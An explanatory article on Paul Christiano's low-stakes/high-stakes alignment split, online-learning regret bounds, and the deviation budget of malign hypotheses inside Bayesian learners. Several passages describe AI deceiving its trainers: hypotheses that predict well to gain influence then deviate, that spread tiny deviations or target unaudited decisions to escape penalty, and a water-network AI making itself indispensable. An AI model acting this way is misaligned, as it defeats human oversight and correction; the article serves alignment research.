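# Low-stakes and high-stakes alignment, and the limited errors of malign hypotheses

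## What is the difference between low-stakes and high-stakes alignment?

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that try to do what the people using them want. In 2021, Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center proposed splitting the problem according to how much damage a single decision can do.

Suppose a phone company puts an AI assistant on its website, and the assistant recommends tariffs that cost customers about £5 a month more than necessary. After a few weeks somebody notices, engineers retrain the assistant on corrected examples, and the bad advice stops. The company can refund everyone. Now suppose a hospital lets an AI system manage its patient records, and the system deletes them along with every backup. Engineers can retrain this system too, and it may never delete anything again, but retraining can't recover the lost records.

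Christiano calls a situation low-stakes when we care very little about any small number of the AI's decisions. We care only about its average behaviour over a period much longer than the time it takes to gather new data and retrain. This requires that no AI system anywhere can corrupt the training process quickly or seize resources from humans, because retraining might then come too late. A situation is high-stakes when a single decision, or a few, can do irreversible damage. The full alignment problem therefore splits roughly into "low stakes" and "handling catastrophes".

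AI systems can do harm even when the stakes are low. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in small steps spread over thousands of days. AI systems could still ruin that world if the humans in it did not know what the steps added up to.

In high-stakes settings, the difficulty is often that failures are rare. In a December 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Christiano described a system that works well except that once in every quadrillion decisions it decides to start killing all the humans. A test run of a billion decisions would have about a one-in-a-million chance of catching this, and the system's average performance would look superb. He would group this case with distributional shift, where the inputs a system meets in use differ from those in its training data. In both cases the dangerous input was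 missing from training, because the world has since changed or because the input was always rare.

### Why Christiano wanted a new division

Researchers already divided the alignment problem into outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment means finding an objective, or way of scoring behaviour, that captures what humans want well enough to train on. Inner alignment means getting a model that robustly pursues that objective rather than some other goal that happened to score well during training.

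Christiano finds the distinction between outer and inner alignment useful for intuition but too vague as a research problem, because it doesn't specify how good the objective has to be. If the objective must reward the right behaviour in every possible situation, probably nobody will ever write one. If it only has to cover the training data, something else must determine what the model should do with a new input. He feared that working on such a vague problem would lead him to assume away the hard part. For example, he might have assumed that a model with a good objective always generalises correctly, even though he thinks that generalising from questions humans can evaluate to questions they can't is a core difficulty.

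The low-stakes assumption removes much of this vagueness. Engineers keep retraining the system on the decisions that come up, so the objective only has to reward the right behaviour on those. The system may do badly for a while when the inputs change, but by assumption we can tolerate that. Christiano also gave the problem a formal target, a limit on how far the system may fall short of an aligned one, so we can check whether a proposed solution meets it.

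Christiano gave Filan a further reason, which is that "low stakes" is an assumption about the environment. It means that nothing in the environment lets an AI system mess things up very fast. Assuming that an AI system will internalise whatever objective its designers train it on is instead a claim about the algorithm, and he likened it to helping yourself to a magical ingredient. A researcher who works under that assumption will drift towards designs that rely mostly on the ingredient. An assumption about the environment carries less of this risk, but still some, because how much one decision can matter depends partly on the training that follows it.

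He started with the low-stakes half mostly because he could define it, whereas he did not quite know how to formulate catastrophes. He also expected the work to carry over to the high-stakes half. A good objective probably looks a lot like the specification needed for adversarial training, in which engineers search for inputs that make a model fail and then train on them. Defining a good objective also probably requires some way of finding out what the model knows, which would help against a model that behaves well only while it has to. If he got stuck, he would at least be stuck on something easier than the whole problem.

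Christiano told Filan that the right techniques probably won't divide along the low-stakes and high-stakes split, or along the one between outer and inner alignment. He uses such splits to decide what to assume away in a given research project. Other researchers have used the low-stakes and high-stakes split the same way. Daniel Ziegler's team, for example, had trained a classifier to filter the output of a text generator. When Filan asked how this work bears on existential risk, Ziegler began with a two-part breakdown of alignment that he credited to Christiano (Filan 2022, *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*).

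### A learner with three hypotheses

Christiano's argument leans on learning theory, and a toy case covers most of the vocabulary. A learner watches a sequence of bits and, before each one, states a probability that it will be a 1. The learner considers three hypotheses, a hypothesis being a rule that assigns probabilities to what comes next:

- Coin gives a 1 probability 0.5 every time.
- Steady gives a 1 probability 0.9 every time.
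- Switch agrees with Steady for ten bits, then gives a 1 probability 0.1 on the eleventh.

Before seeing any bits, the learner has a prior that gives a weight of 0.6 to Coin, 0.3 to Steady and 0.1 to Switch. After each bit, it multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave to the observed bit, then rescales the weights to sum to one. The new weights are the posterior. Suppose every bit is a 1.

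| Ones seen so far | Coin | Steady | Switch | Mixture's probability that the next bit is 1 | Most probable hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.66 | Coin |
| 1 | 0.455 | 0.409 | 0.136 | 0.72 | Coin |
| 2 | 0.316 | 0.513 | 0.171 | 0.77 | Steady |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.656 | 0.219 | 0.85 | Steady |
| 10 | 0.004 | 0.747 | 0.249 | 0.70 | Steady |

A Bayesian mixture averages the three predictions according to their current weights. A maximum a posteriori (MAP) learner instead follows only the most probable hypothesis.

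Coin quickly loses weight. The ratio of Steady's weight to Switch's stays at exactly three to one through all ten bits, because the two have made identical predictions. On the eleventh bit their predictions differ, and the mixture's confidence drops from about 0.90 to 0.70 because a quarter of the weight is on Switch. The MAP learner keeps using Steady, so its confidence doesn't change. If the priors of Steady and Switch were swapped, the MAP learner would follow Switch and its confidence would drop to 0.1.

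This example is a case of online learning, in which the learner predicts, sees the outcome, updates and predicts again, with no separate phases for training and use. Performance is usually measured by regret, which is how much more loss the learner accumulates over a whole run than a chosen comparison policy. Here the loss on each bit is the probability assigned to the wrong value, and the comparison policy is Steady. On the first bit the mixture loses 0.34 and Steady loses 0.10, a gap of 0.24. The next three gaps are roughly 0.18, 0.13 and 0.08, so the regret after four bits is about 0.63. The gaps shrink as the mixture gives more weight to Steady.

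Neural networks don't contain such a list of weighted hypotheses. Engineers train them by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly takes a small random batch of examples, calculates a small change to the network's parameters that would reduce its error on them, and makes that change. The table above therefore doesn't automatically apply to neural networks. Regret still applies, at least as a measure, because it depends only on the learner's performance and not on how it works inside.

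### Where a malign hypothesis could come from

A malign hypothesis is one that predicts well in order to gain influence and then predicts falsely on purpose when that serves its own ends. Switch is only a crude stand-in, since it has no ends and its false prediction is part of its definition. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) describes how a real one could turn up inside an idealised learner whose hypotheses are all possible computer programs, with shorter programs getting more prior weight (the Solomonoff prior). Some very short programs simulate whole universes with simple laws, and intelligent agents might evolve in one of them. These agents could work out that someone elsewhere is using such programs to make decisions, and make their own program's output match what that person observes until a decision worth corrupting comes up. Xu argues that the plan to switch adds no length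 to the program, and so doesn't lower its prior weight, because the agents come up with the plan themselves. Xu guesses that 10 to 1,000 bytes would specify a universe with such agents in it, whereas the learner would have taken in at least a million bytes of information by the time it faced an important decision.

These are guesses, and the argument depends on many steps. In the discussion under *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"*, a critic objected that the agents could never find out which features of their world the program reads off as its output, so they wouldn't know what to manipulate. Christiano replied that they could write to many likely places at once, and that an honest program has a similar difficulty because it has to pick out one particular camera on Earth from everything else in the universe. Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's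 malign prior argument*, took the argument more seriously than before, but noted that the simulated universe would still have to be simple, evolve intelligent life fairly early, have a great deal of spare computing power, and contain agents who care about influencing other universes. Wyeth guesses that the prior probably isn't malign in practice. That seems a reasonable conclusion about the idealised learner, but a malign hypothesis could also arise in a much more ordinary way.

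### From the posts of 2016 to the split of 2021

That route appears in *Handling adversarial errors* (Christiano, 2016), a post that Christiano last updated in February 2016. He observes that no training period covers everything, so a learner will keep making some mistakes in use. Theory can often cap the total number of mistakes but provides little information about when they will occur, and they might occur at the worst possible time. To show why, he imagines aliens who breed humans to solve puzzles by allowing one child per puzzle solved. The humans evolve to care about many other things. If they learn that their answers affect the outside world, they may give a wrong one in order to escape. A training process that keeps whichever models perform well could likewise keep a model that performs well only because its survival depends on doing so. This scenario requires a selection process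 and a very capable model, but it doesn't require other universes. Christiano still called both scenarios in the post somewhat outlandish, and did not know whether anything like them could happen.

He saw three ways to respond. Researchers could abandon supervised learning (training on examples with known answers), which he thought would be a massive handicap. They could try to understand it well enough to control when errors happen, which he thought was far off and perhaps impossible. His preferred option was to build systems that survive a small number of errors even if an adversary picks the timing.

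*Learning with catastrophes* (Christiano, 2016) defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that we are not willing to let it happen even once, such as a self-driving car accelerating to 65 mph in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian. A guarantee of at most ten mistakes is therefore not enough if any of them could be a catastrophe. In *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?*, nostalgebraist (2024) dates the malign-prior argument to the same year and doubts that it makes sense.

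Tolerance for a few badly timed errors had earlier been something to engineer into a system. By 2021, Christiano was treating it as an assumption about the situation, which he called low stakes, and he put whatever broke that assumption into the other half of the problem, high-stakes alignment. He then said he didn't know how to formulate catastrophes, which is a little odd because he had published a model of them five years earlier. That model relies on a judge who can recognise a catastrophic action when shown one. For a powerful AI system, the judge would have to be a team of humans and AI more competent than the system itself, and in 2021 nobody knew how to build one. That may be why he no longer considered the model a full formulation, though he did not give this as his reason.

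## Why can retraining make up for low-stakes failures?

An AI system in a low-stakes setting still does some damage before engineers correct it, because retraining can't undo a mistake. Christiano claims that this damage stays small compared with everything at stake if the system runs for long enough. He states it formally and sketches a short proof that relies on online learning.

### The formal goal

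The AI system receives inputs `x[1]` to `x[T]`, one per step, and responds to each with an output, `y[1]` to `y[T]`. Christiano defines three further quantities:

- `U[t](y)` is the expected utility (a number for how well things turn out overall) if the AI outputs y at step t and is aligned at every later step.
- ρ, the per-decision stake, is the largest difference that the choice of y can make to `U[t](y)` at any step.
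- k, the latency, is the delay before training catches up. Engineers can train the system on everything up to step t before it has to make decision t + k. At k = 1 they retrain it after every decision.

The goal is a total utility within O(ρk√T) of what an aligned model would have achieved, meaning that the gap is at most a constant times ρk√T, where the constant doesn't depend on ρ, k or T. The product ρk is roughly the damage the system can do before retraining takes effect, and the bound is useful only if this damage is small compared with the total value at stake.

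Christiano also assumes that the AI sometimes acts at random. Otherwise `U[t](y)` would be undefined for any output that the AI never gives.

### Why the losses add up

Suppose an AI system orders stock for a small shop for three weeks. If it orders every week as an aligned model would, the expected profit is £1,000. In week 1 it orders too much milk and some goes off, so the expected profit falls to £980 even if it orders perfectly from then on. In week 2 it orders exactly what the aligned model would. In week 3 it orders too little bread, and the shop ends up with a profit of £950.

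| Week | Profit if the AI makes the aligned choice this week and afterwards | Profit if the AI makes its actual choice this week and the aligned choice afterwards | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £1,000 | £980 | £20 |
| 2 | £980 | £980 | £0 |
| 3 | £980 | £950 | £30 |

The weekly losses add up to £50, which is exactly the gap between the £1,000 and the £950. This is no accident. "Aligned from week 2 onwards" describes both the £980 at the end of the first row and the £980 at the start of the second. If `y*[t]` is the aligned model's output at step t, the general rule is `U[t+1](y*[t+1]) = U[t](y[t])`. Strictly, this holds on average, because new information such as the weather arrives between the two decisions. When the losses are added together, everything in the middle cancels:

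```
  U[1](y*[1]) − U[1](y[1])
+ U[2](y*[2]) − U[2](y[2])
+ U[3](y*[3]) − U[3](y[3])
= U[1](y*[1]) − U[3](y[3])
```

The last line is the utility of being aligned throughout minus the utility the AI actually achieved. A sum that collapses like this is called a telescoping sum, and it works the same way for a million steps. The textbook *Online Learning* (Orabona, 2019) counts regret as positive when the learner did worse than the comparison policy, and the sum above follows that convention. Christiano's post writes the overall regret as actual minus aligned utility, which changes only the sign.

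The telescoping step turns one long problem, in which early decisions affect later ones, into a series of separate decisions that each have a score, which online learning can handle. Before Christiano used this step, Ross and Bagnell (2014) proved the same identity in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*. They call it the performance difference lemma and credit it to earlier work. They imagine that a learner controls a system for the first t steps and an expert then takes over, and they add up the change in performance each time the handover moves one step later.

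They also show why the score has to include later consequences. Suppose a learner copies an expert driver near a cliff and is scored only on how often it agrees with the expert. It might learn to drive off the cliff, because from then on the expert would just keep going straight and be easy to copy. Scoring each action by its consequences avoids this.

`U[t](y)` assumes an aligned future even though the AI may not be aligned. The notes *low vs high stakes alignment* call this part of the definition subtle, since it would seem more natural to ask how much harm an action causes. The assumption is useful in practice because it lets engineers add up the losses over the situations the AI actually gets into, which are the ones they have data on. Ross and Bagnell also study the alternative, which scores each action by assuming that the learner will keep following its current policy. For that method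 to work well, engineers need examples from the situations that a good policy would reach, and no known method guarantees that they will get them.

The same notes raise an awkward example, a catastrophe that needs 100 preconditions, each harmless in itself. If an aligned successor would never meet the last one, meeting the first 99 doesn't reduce U, and the whole loss falls on the decision that completes the set. That makes ρ enormous, so the situation was never low-stakes. If each precondition is hard to reverse, or if somebody else might complete the set, the loss is spread across the steps, and the situation may be low-stakes.

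### Where the square root comes from

The argument so far shows that the total loss equals the regret, but not that the regret stays small. Hazan (2019), in *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization*, gives the standard reason to expect that it does. The learner's current settings can be pictured as a point in space, and each decision comes with a loss function that gives every point a height. The function is convex if it is shaped like a bowl, with no separate dips to get stuck in. After each decision, the learner takes a small step downhill on that decision's loss function. Hazan proves that if the loss functions are convex, the regret over T decisions against the best single point, chosen with hindsight, is at most (3/2)GD√T, where D is the greatest distance between two allowed points and G is the steepest slope.

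The proof is short, and it is even shorter if every step has the same size, η:

1. Suppose the learner's loss on one decision is higher than the best point's loss by an amount r. Because the function is convex, a step downhill is then also a step towards the best point. It reduces the squared distance to that point by at least 2ηr, minus at most η²G² for overshooting.
2. The squared distance starts at no more than D² and can't fall below zero. Over T decisions, 2η times the regret is therefore at most D² + Tη²G².
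3. Choosing η = D/(G√T) gives a regret of at most GD√T.

Every serious mistake moves the learner closer to the best point, which is only a limited distance away. Small steps take longer to get there and large ones overshoot more, and the step size that best balances these effects gives the √T. Hazan's steps shrink over time, so the learner doesn't need to know T in advance, but using shrinking steps adds the extra factor of 3/2.

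The average regret per decision falls as 1/√T. Ignoring the factor of 3/2, it is at most a tenth of GD after 100 decisions and at most a thousandth after a million. In Christiano's setting, the loss from any one decision is at most ρ, so ρ replaces GD, up to a constant, and the total loss at k = 1 is about ρ√T. He works through only the k = 1 case and expects larger values of k to behave similarly.

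Engineers can't measure the exact slope of the expected loss, but a noisy estimate is enough if it is right on average, so they can use SGD. Hazan also shows that no algorithm can guarantee in general that regret grows more slowly than √T, even when the losses are drawn at random from one fixed distribution. If every loss function curves upwards by at least some minimum amount, the regret grows only with the logarithm of T.

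The theorem requires a limit on how large each loss can be, and assuming low stakes is a way to meet this requirement. Without a limit, Hazan notes, an adversary could make the first loss so large compared with the later ones that the learner would never recover. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) similarly notes that most algorithms with formal regret guarantees assume that every mistake is recoverable, and essentially work by trying everything.

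### Why a change in the inputs costs little

In an earlier post, *Online guarantees and AI control* (2015), Christiano compared two kinds of guarantee to address distributional shift. A batch guarantee covers only new examples from the same distribution as the training data. He considered it more or less impossible to use rigorously in practice, because data collected after training normally come from a different distribution. An online guarantee covers any sequence of examples, including one that changes abruptly halfway through.

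Suppose the phone company replaces all its tariffs overnight. Its assistant keeps recommending tariffs that no longer exist until engineers retrain it on the new ones. If that takes 500 conversations, the company loses at most 500ρ in the meantime, and the advice then improves as training continues.

The regret bound is simplest if a single setting of the model could handle both the old and new tariffs, because the comparison policy then stays the same. If the best policy keeps changing, the bound gets worse. Orabona calls regret against a moving comparison "dynamic regret". With a suitable step size, his bound is GD√T multiplied by (1 + P/D), where P is the total distance that the comparison moves. Three moves across the full width of the allowed space would make the bound four times as large. If the comparison moves a long way at every step, the bound is too large to be useful.

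Christiano needs some result of this kind because the model he compares the AI with also changes during training. At each step, he uses an aligned model about as capable as the AI at that point, and training keeps making the AI more capable. He expects similar methods to give a bound here too. He would also accept a comparison with the single most capable aligned model at the end of training, although he thinks that bound would be somewhat harder to get.

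Christiano has a good reason for comparing the AI with a model of equal capability. In a 2015 post, he imagines a predictor guaranteed only to do as well overall as a human. The predictor can also predict some trivial detail that looks random to humans. Its correct predictions of that detail can offset completely wrong answers to important questions, so its overall score never falls below the human's. A person who used the predictor for the trivial details and their own judgement for the important questions would do far better. Requiring the predictor to match such improved versions of itself therefore rules out this failure, though Christiano found the solution unsatisfying.

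### How much does latency matter?

Suppose an AI system makes a million decisions, and each can affect at most 1/100,000 of the total value at stake. Then √T is 1,000, and ρ√T is 1% of the total. Ignoring constants, the bound depends on latency as follows:

| Latency (k) | Value at risk before retraining (ρk) | Christiano's bound (ρk√T) | Bound for convex losses (ρ√(kT)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 1% | 1% |
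| 10 | 0.01% | 10% | 3% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 100% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 10% | more than 100% | 100% |

At a latency of 10, Christiano's bound allows a loss of 10% of the total value. At a latency of 100, it allows the loss of everything, so it guarantees nothing. If the system runs longer, making 100 million decisions with 100 times as much total value at stake, the bound at a latency of 100 falls back to 10%.

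The last column of the table is lower because, when the losses are convex, delay does less harm than Christiano's formula allows. *Online Strongly Convex Optimization with Unknown Delays* (2021) describes a way to show this, which it credits to Weinberger and Ordentlich (2002). Engineers run k copies of the learner in turn, so each copy makes every k-th decision and always has its feedback by its next turn. Each copy makes T/k decisions and so has a regret of about √(T/k). The k copies together have a regret of about k√(T/k) = √(kT). *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* (Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy, 2026) reports that this is the best possible rate for a fixed delay.

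So at a latency of 100, the guarantee for convex losses would still protect 90% of the value. This is not an objection to Christiano's target, which is easier to meet than it needed to be.

### What the argument assumes

The proof assumes a perfect objective, meaning engineers can compute `U[t](y)` exactly, but Christiano concedes that they can't. The best decision may depend on facts that are hard to establish, and feedback on it may not arrive for years. For example, if an AI system helps choose the route of a new railway, nobody will know for decades how many people wanted to use it.

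Christiano therefore settles for the weaker goal that the AI should do as well as the aligned model in subjective expectation. That means judging each decision by what one could reasonably believe at the time. Building a railway that looked worthwhile counts as a good decision even if the town at the end of the line later empties out. He doesn't think this changes the basic picture.

It does weaken the guarantee, though. SGD can still keep regret small on whatever scores the engineers supply, but good scores now mean good results only if the beliefs behind them are sound. The telescoping step also depends on those beliefs being consistent. If the evaluators' estimates drift predictably, for example with each week's forecast tending to be gloomier than the last, the middle terms of the sum no longer cancel.

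Engineers also need feedback on the decisions that actually arise. Christiano stresses in his 2015 post that needing less feedback is quite different from needing none. The kind of feedback matters too. When a learner can see how every alternative would have done, its regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of alternatives. When it sees only the result of the option it chose, it may have to try them all, and its regret typically grows in proportion to their number. The phone company is closer to this harder case, because it finds out how a customer got on with one tariff, not the others.

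The guarantee can still hold when some feedback arrives very late. Ryabchenko and colleagues use a technique that ignores the few decisions whose feedback is exceptionally delayed and learns from the rest. In the example above, ignoring 100 of the million decisions would lose at most 0.1% of the total value. The technique doesn't help if most of the feedback takes years.

Finally, training has to be able to find an aligned model. In Ross and Bagnell's version of the argument, the learned policy's cost is at most the expert's cost plus T times the sum of two averages, plus a further term that vanishes with more training. One average is the regret, which shrinks as training goes on. The other is how far the best policy the learner could learn falls short of the expert, which no amount of training reduces. In their example, two roads lead to the same destination, a short narrow one between cliffs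 and a longer safe one. The expert takes the narrow road. The learner could never drive it safely, but it scores each action by how well the expert would do afterwards, so it heads for the narrow road and eventually falls off.

Christiano replies that any satisfactory alignment method already has to explain why an aligned model is not much harder to find than an unaligned one. He also says that if SGD fails to find the best model, that hurts aligned and unaligned models alike. This seems fair as a comparison between AI systems. But a reader objected that the relevant comparison may be with whatever people would use instead of the AI, such as human workers, who could do better than anything SGD can find. Hazan's theorem also doesn't cover neural networks, because their losses aren't convex, and Christiano only argues that something similar should hold for them.

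### How small losses can still end in disaster

Low stakes limit the damage from one decision, but in the example above, 100,000 bad decisions could lose everything, and the AI system makes a million. Only training on accurate scores limits the total damage.

Things can still go wrong in Christiano's example of a world full of safeguards, where every big change takes thousands of small steps. Suppose an AI system runs a city's water network and makes one small change to the control software each day. Every change passes the engineers' tests, but each makes the network slightly harder to run without the AI, so the city loses a thousandth of the network's value. After 1,000 days, only the AI can run it.

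If the engineers could see the damage from each change and retrained the system every day, the bound would limit the total loss to about 3% of the network's value, since ρ√T is √1,000 divided by 1,000. But they see working software and score every change as a success, so they record no regret while the city loses the whole network. More frequent retraining wouldn't help, because each round would reward the system for the changes that do the damage.

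This is why Christiano thinks the main difficulty in the low-stakes setting is finding a good objective. The phone company can correct its assistant because somebody notices that customers are paying too much, but the city's engineers would need some way to find out what the AI system knows about its own changes. A later reviewer of Christiano's post was more optimistic and judged that existing techniques are good enough to count the low-stakes problem as solved, but conceded that nobody is close to a formal proof. For the reviewer to be right, those techniques would have to work on the water network as well as on the phone tariffs.

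## How many errors can a malign hypothesis make, and which would it choose?

The city lost its water network because the engineers scored harmful changes as successes. Suppose instead that every score is accurate. A malign hypothesis inside the learner can still mislead it, but each time it does, the outcome counts against the hypothesis and reduces its influence. The hypothesis therefore has a deviation budget, an upper limit on how much, or how often, it can mislead the learner. For a Bayesian learner, a few lines of algebra give the size of that budget, but not when the hypothesis will use it.

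### A limit on total error

Surprise is a convenient measure of error here. If a learner gave probability p to what then happened, its surprise is log₂(1/p) bits, which is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2, 2 bits for 1/4 and about 0.15 bits for 0.9. Probabilities of successive events multiply, so their surprises add. A learner's total surprise over a sequence is therefore log₂(1/P), where P is the probability it gave to the whole sequence.

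The limit follows in three steps:

1. The probability that a Bayesian mixture gives to a sequence x, written ξ(x), is the weighted average of the probabilities its hypotheses give. If the true hypothesis μ has prior weight w, one term in that average is w·μ(x).
2. None of the other terms can be negative, so ξ(x) ≥ w·μ(x).
3. Taking logarithms gives log₂(1/ξ(x)) ≤ log₂(1/μ(x)) + log₂(1/w).

So the mixture's total surprise can exceed the true hypothesis's by at most log₂(1/w) bits, however long the sequence is. The same algebra applies to any other hypothesis in the mixture.

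In the earlier example with Coin, Steady and Switch, Steady began with a weight of 0.3, so the mixture's excess over Steady could never pass log₂(1/0.3), or 1.74 bits. After ten 1s the excess was 1.32 bits. Switch's false prediction on the eleventh bit added 0.36, so the excess could grow by only about 0.06 bits after that.

The remaining allowance is log₂(1/w), where w is the true hypothesis's current weight. Training shrinks it only by reducing the weight of hypotheses that predict badly. The hypothesis Switch predicted well for ten bits, so it gained weight instead.

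The average excess surprise on one step, with outcomes weighted by their probability under the true hypothesis, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true prediction and the mixture's. The expected total KL divergence is therefore at most log₂(1/w) bits, or ln(1/w) in natural units. Ray Solomonoff proved a result of this kind for the Solomonoff prior in 1978. *General Loss Bounds for Universal Sequence Prediction* (Hutter, 2001) extended it to any countable list of hypotheses with any positive weights. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) measures predictors' performance by their total squared error, as Solomonoff did, and bounds that error by the total KL divergence.

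If the true hypothesis has a prior weight of 2⁻²⁰, roughly one in a million, the limit is 20 bits, or 13.9 natural units. Under the Solomonoff prior, the limit in bits is the length of the shortest program for the true hypothesis.

The standard limit can be far too high. Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, imagine a learner that sees the same complicated picture over and over. A 512 by 512 colour image can contain about 6.3 million bits of information, so the standard limit is 6.3 million bits, although any sensible predictor would expect the same picture again after a few repetitions. Chernov and his colleagues derive a tighter limit on future errors, which depends on how much the past observations reveal about the truth.

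But there is no such limit on the error at a particular moment. For simple problems, such as estimating the bias of a coin, the error after n observations typically shrinks as 1/√n, but Chernov and colleagues note that the Solomonoff prior is too broad for any useful statement about its accuracy at a particular time. For example, a hypothesis that predicts the same picture until next Tuesday and a different one afterwards is consistent with every repetition before Tuesday.

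### Why it matters how the learner combines its hypotheses

Outright mistakes are easier to picture than bits, so suppose a learner starts with 2²⁰ (1,048,576) equally weighted hypotheses. Each predicts yes or no with complete certainty, and one is always right.

The learner can take a majority vote and discard every hypothesis that gets an answer wrong. Whenever the vote is wrong, at least half of the remaining hypotheses were wrong, and the learner discards them all. After 20 mistakes only the true hypothesis can be left, so the learner makes at most 20 mistakes. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) gives this proof, and *Better Bounds for the Distributed Experts Problem* (2026) calls the method a folklore "halving" algorithm. The proof also works for a weighted vote if the hypotheses have unequal weights. Each mistake removes at least half of the remaining weight, so a true hypothesis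 that starts with a weight of 2⁻²⁰ holds all the remaining weight after 20 mistakes.

A MAP learner follows one hypothesis at a time, so a mistake may eliminate only that one. It could make 1,048,575 mistakes before it reaches the truth. Poland and Hutter, in *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction*, construct a case close to this, in which every bit in the sequence is a 1. The first false hypothesis predicts 0s from the start, the second predicts a single 1 and then 0s, the third predicts two 1s and then 0s, and so on. Exactly one surviving hypothesis is wrong at each step, and a MAP learner that breaks ties badly always follows that one.

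A majority vote on the same sequence would go wrong at most once, at the end, when one false hypothesis and the true one are tied. In Poland and Hutter's version, the predictor hedges between 0 and 1 at every step instead of being completely wrong, but its total error still grows in proportion to the number of hypotheses. Their general bound on total error for such learners is of order 1/w, compared with ln(1/w) for the mixture. With w = 2⁻²⁰, that is about a million compared with 14. The difference matters in practice because, as they point out, many common machine-learning methods amount to finding one good model and then using only that.

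In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post about a safer kind of imitation learner, one participant called such an unlucky sequence preposterous in the real world. If the first observation is a paragraph of English, a large share of the wrong hypotheses will fail to predict it and drop out together, so a MAP learner would eliminate them nearly as fast as a majority vote would. This seems right for hypotheses that are merely mistaken, but not for malign hypotheses that deviate at different times. The participant conceded that this fast elimination might end once only those were left.

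### How many deviations can one malign hypothesis afford?

The limits so far cover everything that can mislead the learner. The budget of a single malign hypothesis comes from its posterior odds against the true one, which change after each observation like this:

```
new odds = old odds × (malign hypothesis's probability for what happened)
                      ÷ (true hypothesis's probability for what happened)
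```

When the two hypotheses make the same prediction, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. The malign hypothesis loses probability relative to the other only when it deviates, so it can match the other's predictions for years before then without becoming relatively less likely.

Suppose a company uses a learner to vet payment requests. For each request, the learner predicts whether the auditors will find it fraudulent, and the company blocks the payment if the probability of fraud is 0.5 or more. The auditors later report what they found. Only two hypotheses matter, one true and one malign, and the malign one starts with odds of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, to 1 in its favor. On some payments, the true hypothesis gives fraud a probability of 0.8 and the malign one gives it 0.2. If such a payment turns out to be fraudulent, the malign hypothesis's odds fall by a factor of four, a loss of 2 bits.

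| Deviation | Malign hypothesis's odds beforehand | Mixture's probability of fraud | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 to 1 | 0.20 | approved |
| 2 | 256 to 1 | 0.20 | approved |
| 3 | 64 to 1 | 0.21 | approved |
| 4 | 16 to 1 | 0.24 | approved |
| 5 | 4 to 1 | 0.32 | approved |
| 6 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 | blocked |

The malign hypothesis controls the prediction five times. As a rule of thumb, the number of deviations is the hypothesis's head start in bits divided by the number of bits it loses with each deviation. Here that is 10 divided by 2.

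The table assumes that all these payments are fraudulent. Under the true hypothesis, one in five is expected to be legitimate, and the malign hypothesis gains 2 bits on each of those. It therefore loses an average of 1.2 bits per deviation and can deviate about eight times before the odds are even.

The malign hypothesis can also cause more errors by deviating less from the truth. If it gives fraud a probability of 0.4, it loses only 1 bit per deviation and still gets nine fraudulent payments approved in a row. On the tenth, its odds are down to 2 to 1 and the mixture's probability of fraud is 0.53, so the company blocks the payment.

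A deterministic hypothesis can't hedge like this, so it can deviate only once. It gives fraud a probability of zero, so a single fraudulent payment reduces its odds to zero.

### How the budget stretches

These small numbers depend on deviations being large and visible, feedback being prompt, and the mixture containing a true hypothesis. If any of these conditions is missing, a malign hypothesis can make many more errors.

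The penalty for a small shift in probability is proportional to the square of the shift, so a shift a tenth as large incurs a hundredth of the penalty. Suppose a learner chooses between two equally good suppliers a million times, imitating a buyer who picks each half the time. A malign hypothesis raises the probability of choosing supplier A from 50% to 50.26%. The penalty is about 0.00002 bits per choice, or 20 bits in total, and supplier A gets about 2,600 extra orders. A limit of 20 bits that allows at most 20 outright mistakes in a majority vote therefore allows about 2,600 changed decisions here.

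The calculation uses the total variation distance between two predictions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. In the supplier example it is 0.0026 per choice. An inequality from Chernov and colleagues implies that twice the square of this distance is at most the KL divergence in natural units. The squared distances therefore add up to at most 13.9 ÷ 2, or about 6.9. *On the Existence and Convergence Computable Universal Priors* states Solomonoff's theorem in almost the same form, with a total squared error of at most ½ ln 2 times the length of the shortest program for the truth, plus a constant. For a fixed sum of squares, the sum of the distances is largest when the distance is the same at every step, which gives √(1,000,000 × 6.9), or about 2,600.

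This total grows with the square root of the number of decisions, like the regret in the low-stakes argument, so 100 million choices would allow about 26,000 extra orders. The figure is a maximum. If the buyer picked supplier A 99.9% of the time, the same shift would be much easier to detect, and 20 bits would allow fewer than 200 changed orders. Because these deviations are tiny and scattered, they mostly threaten average performance and would do little to help a malign hypothesis cause one drastic action.

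Missing feedback does more damage. Christiano's 2016 post on adversarial errors points out that a learner's guarantee counts an error only when the learner receives a bad payoff and can learn from it. If humans check a random 1% of its decisions, each counted error comes with about 99 bad decisions that nobody notices. If auditors checked payments at that rate, the five fraudulent payments in the table would become about 500. Christiano considers this perhaps the biggest reason to check a significant share of decisions.

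The limit on errors holds only if the malign hypothesis can't predict which decisions humans will check. If it could, it would deviate only on the others and never be penalized. There is also no limit without feedback. Christiano's example is a system that engineers train for a month and then release without further training. If the world differs from the training data in some way that matters, the system may make the same mistake repeatedly, and the theory doesn't limit how often.

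The limit on total error also assumes realizability, meaning that the true hypothesis is in the mixture. If it is, the odds of any other hypothesis against it do not rise on average. A malign hypothesis's odds against the truth can still rise by chance, but the probability that they ever reach 1,000 times their starting value is at most one in 1,000.

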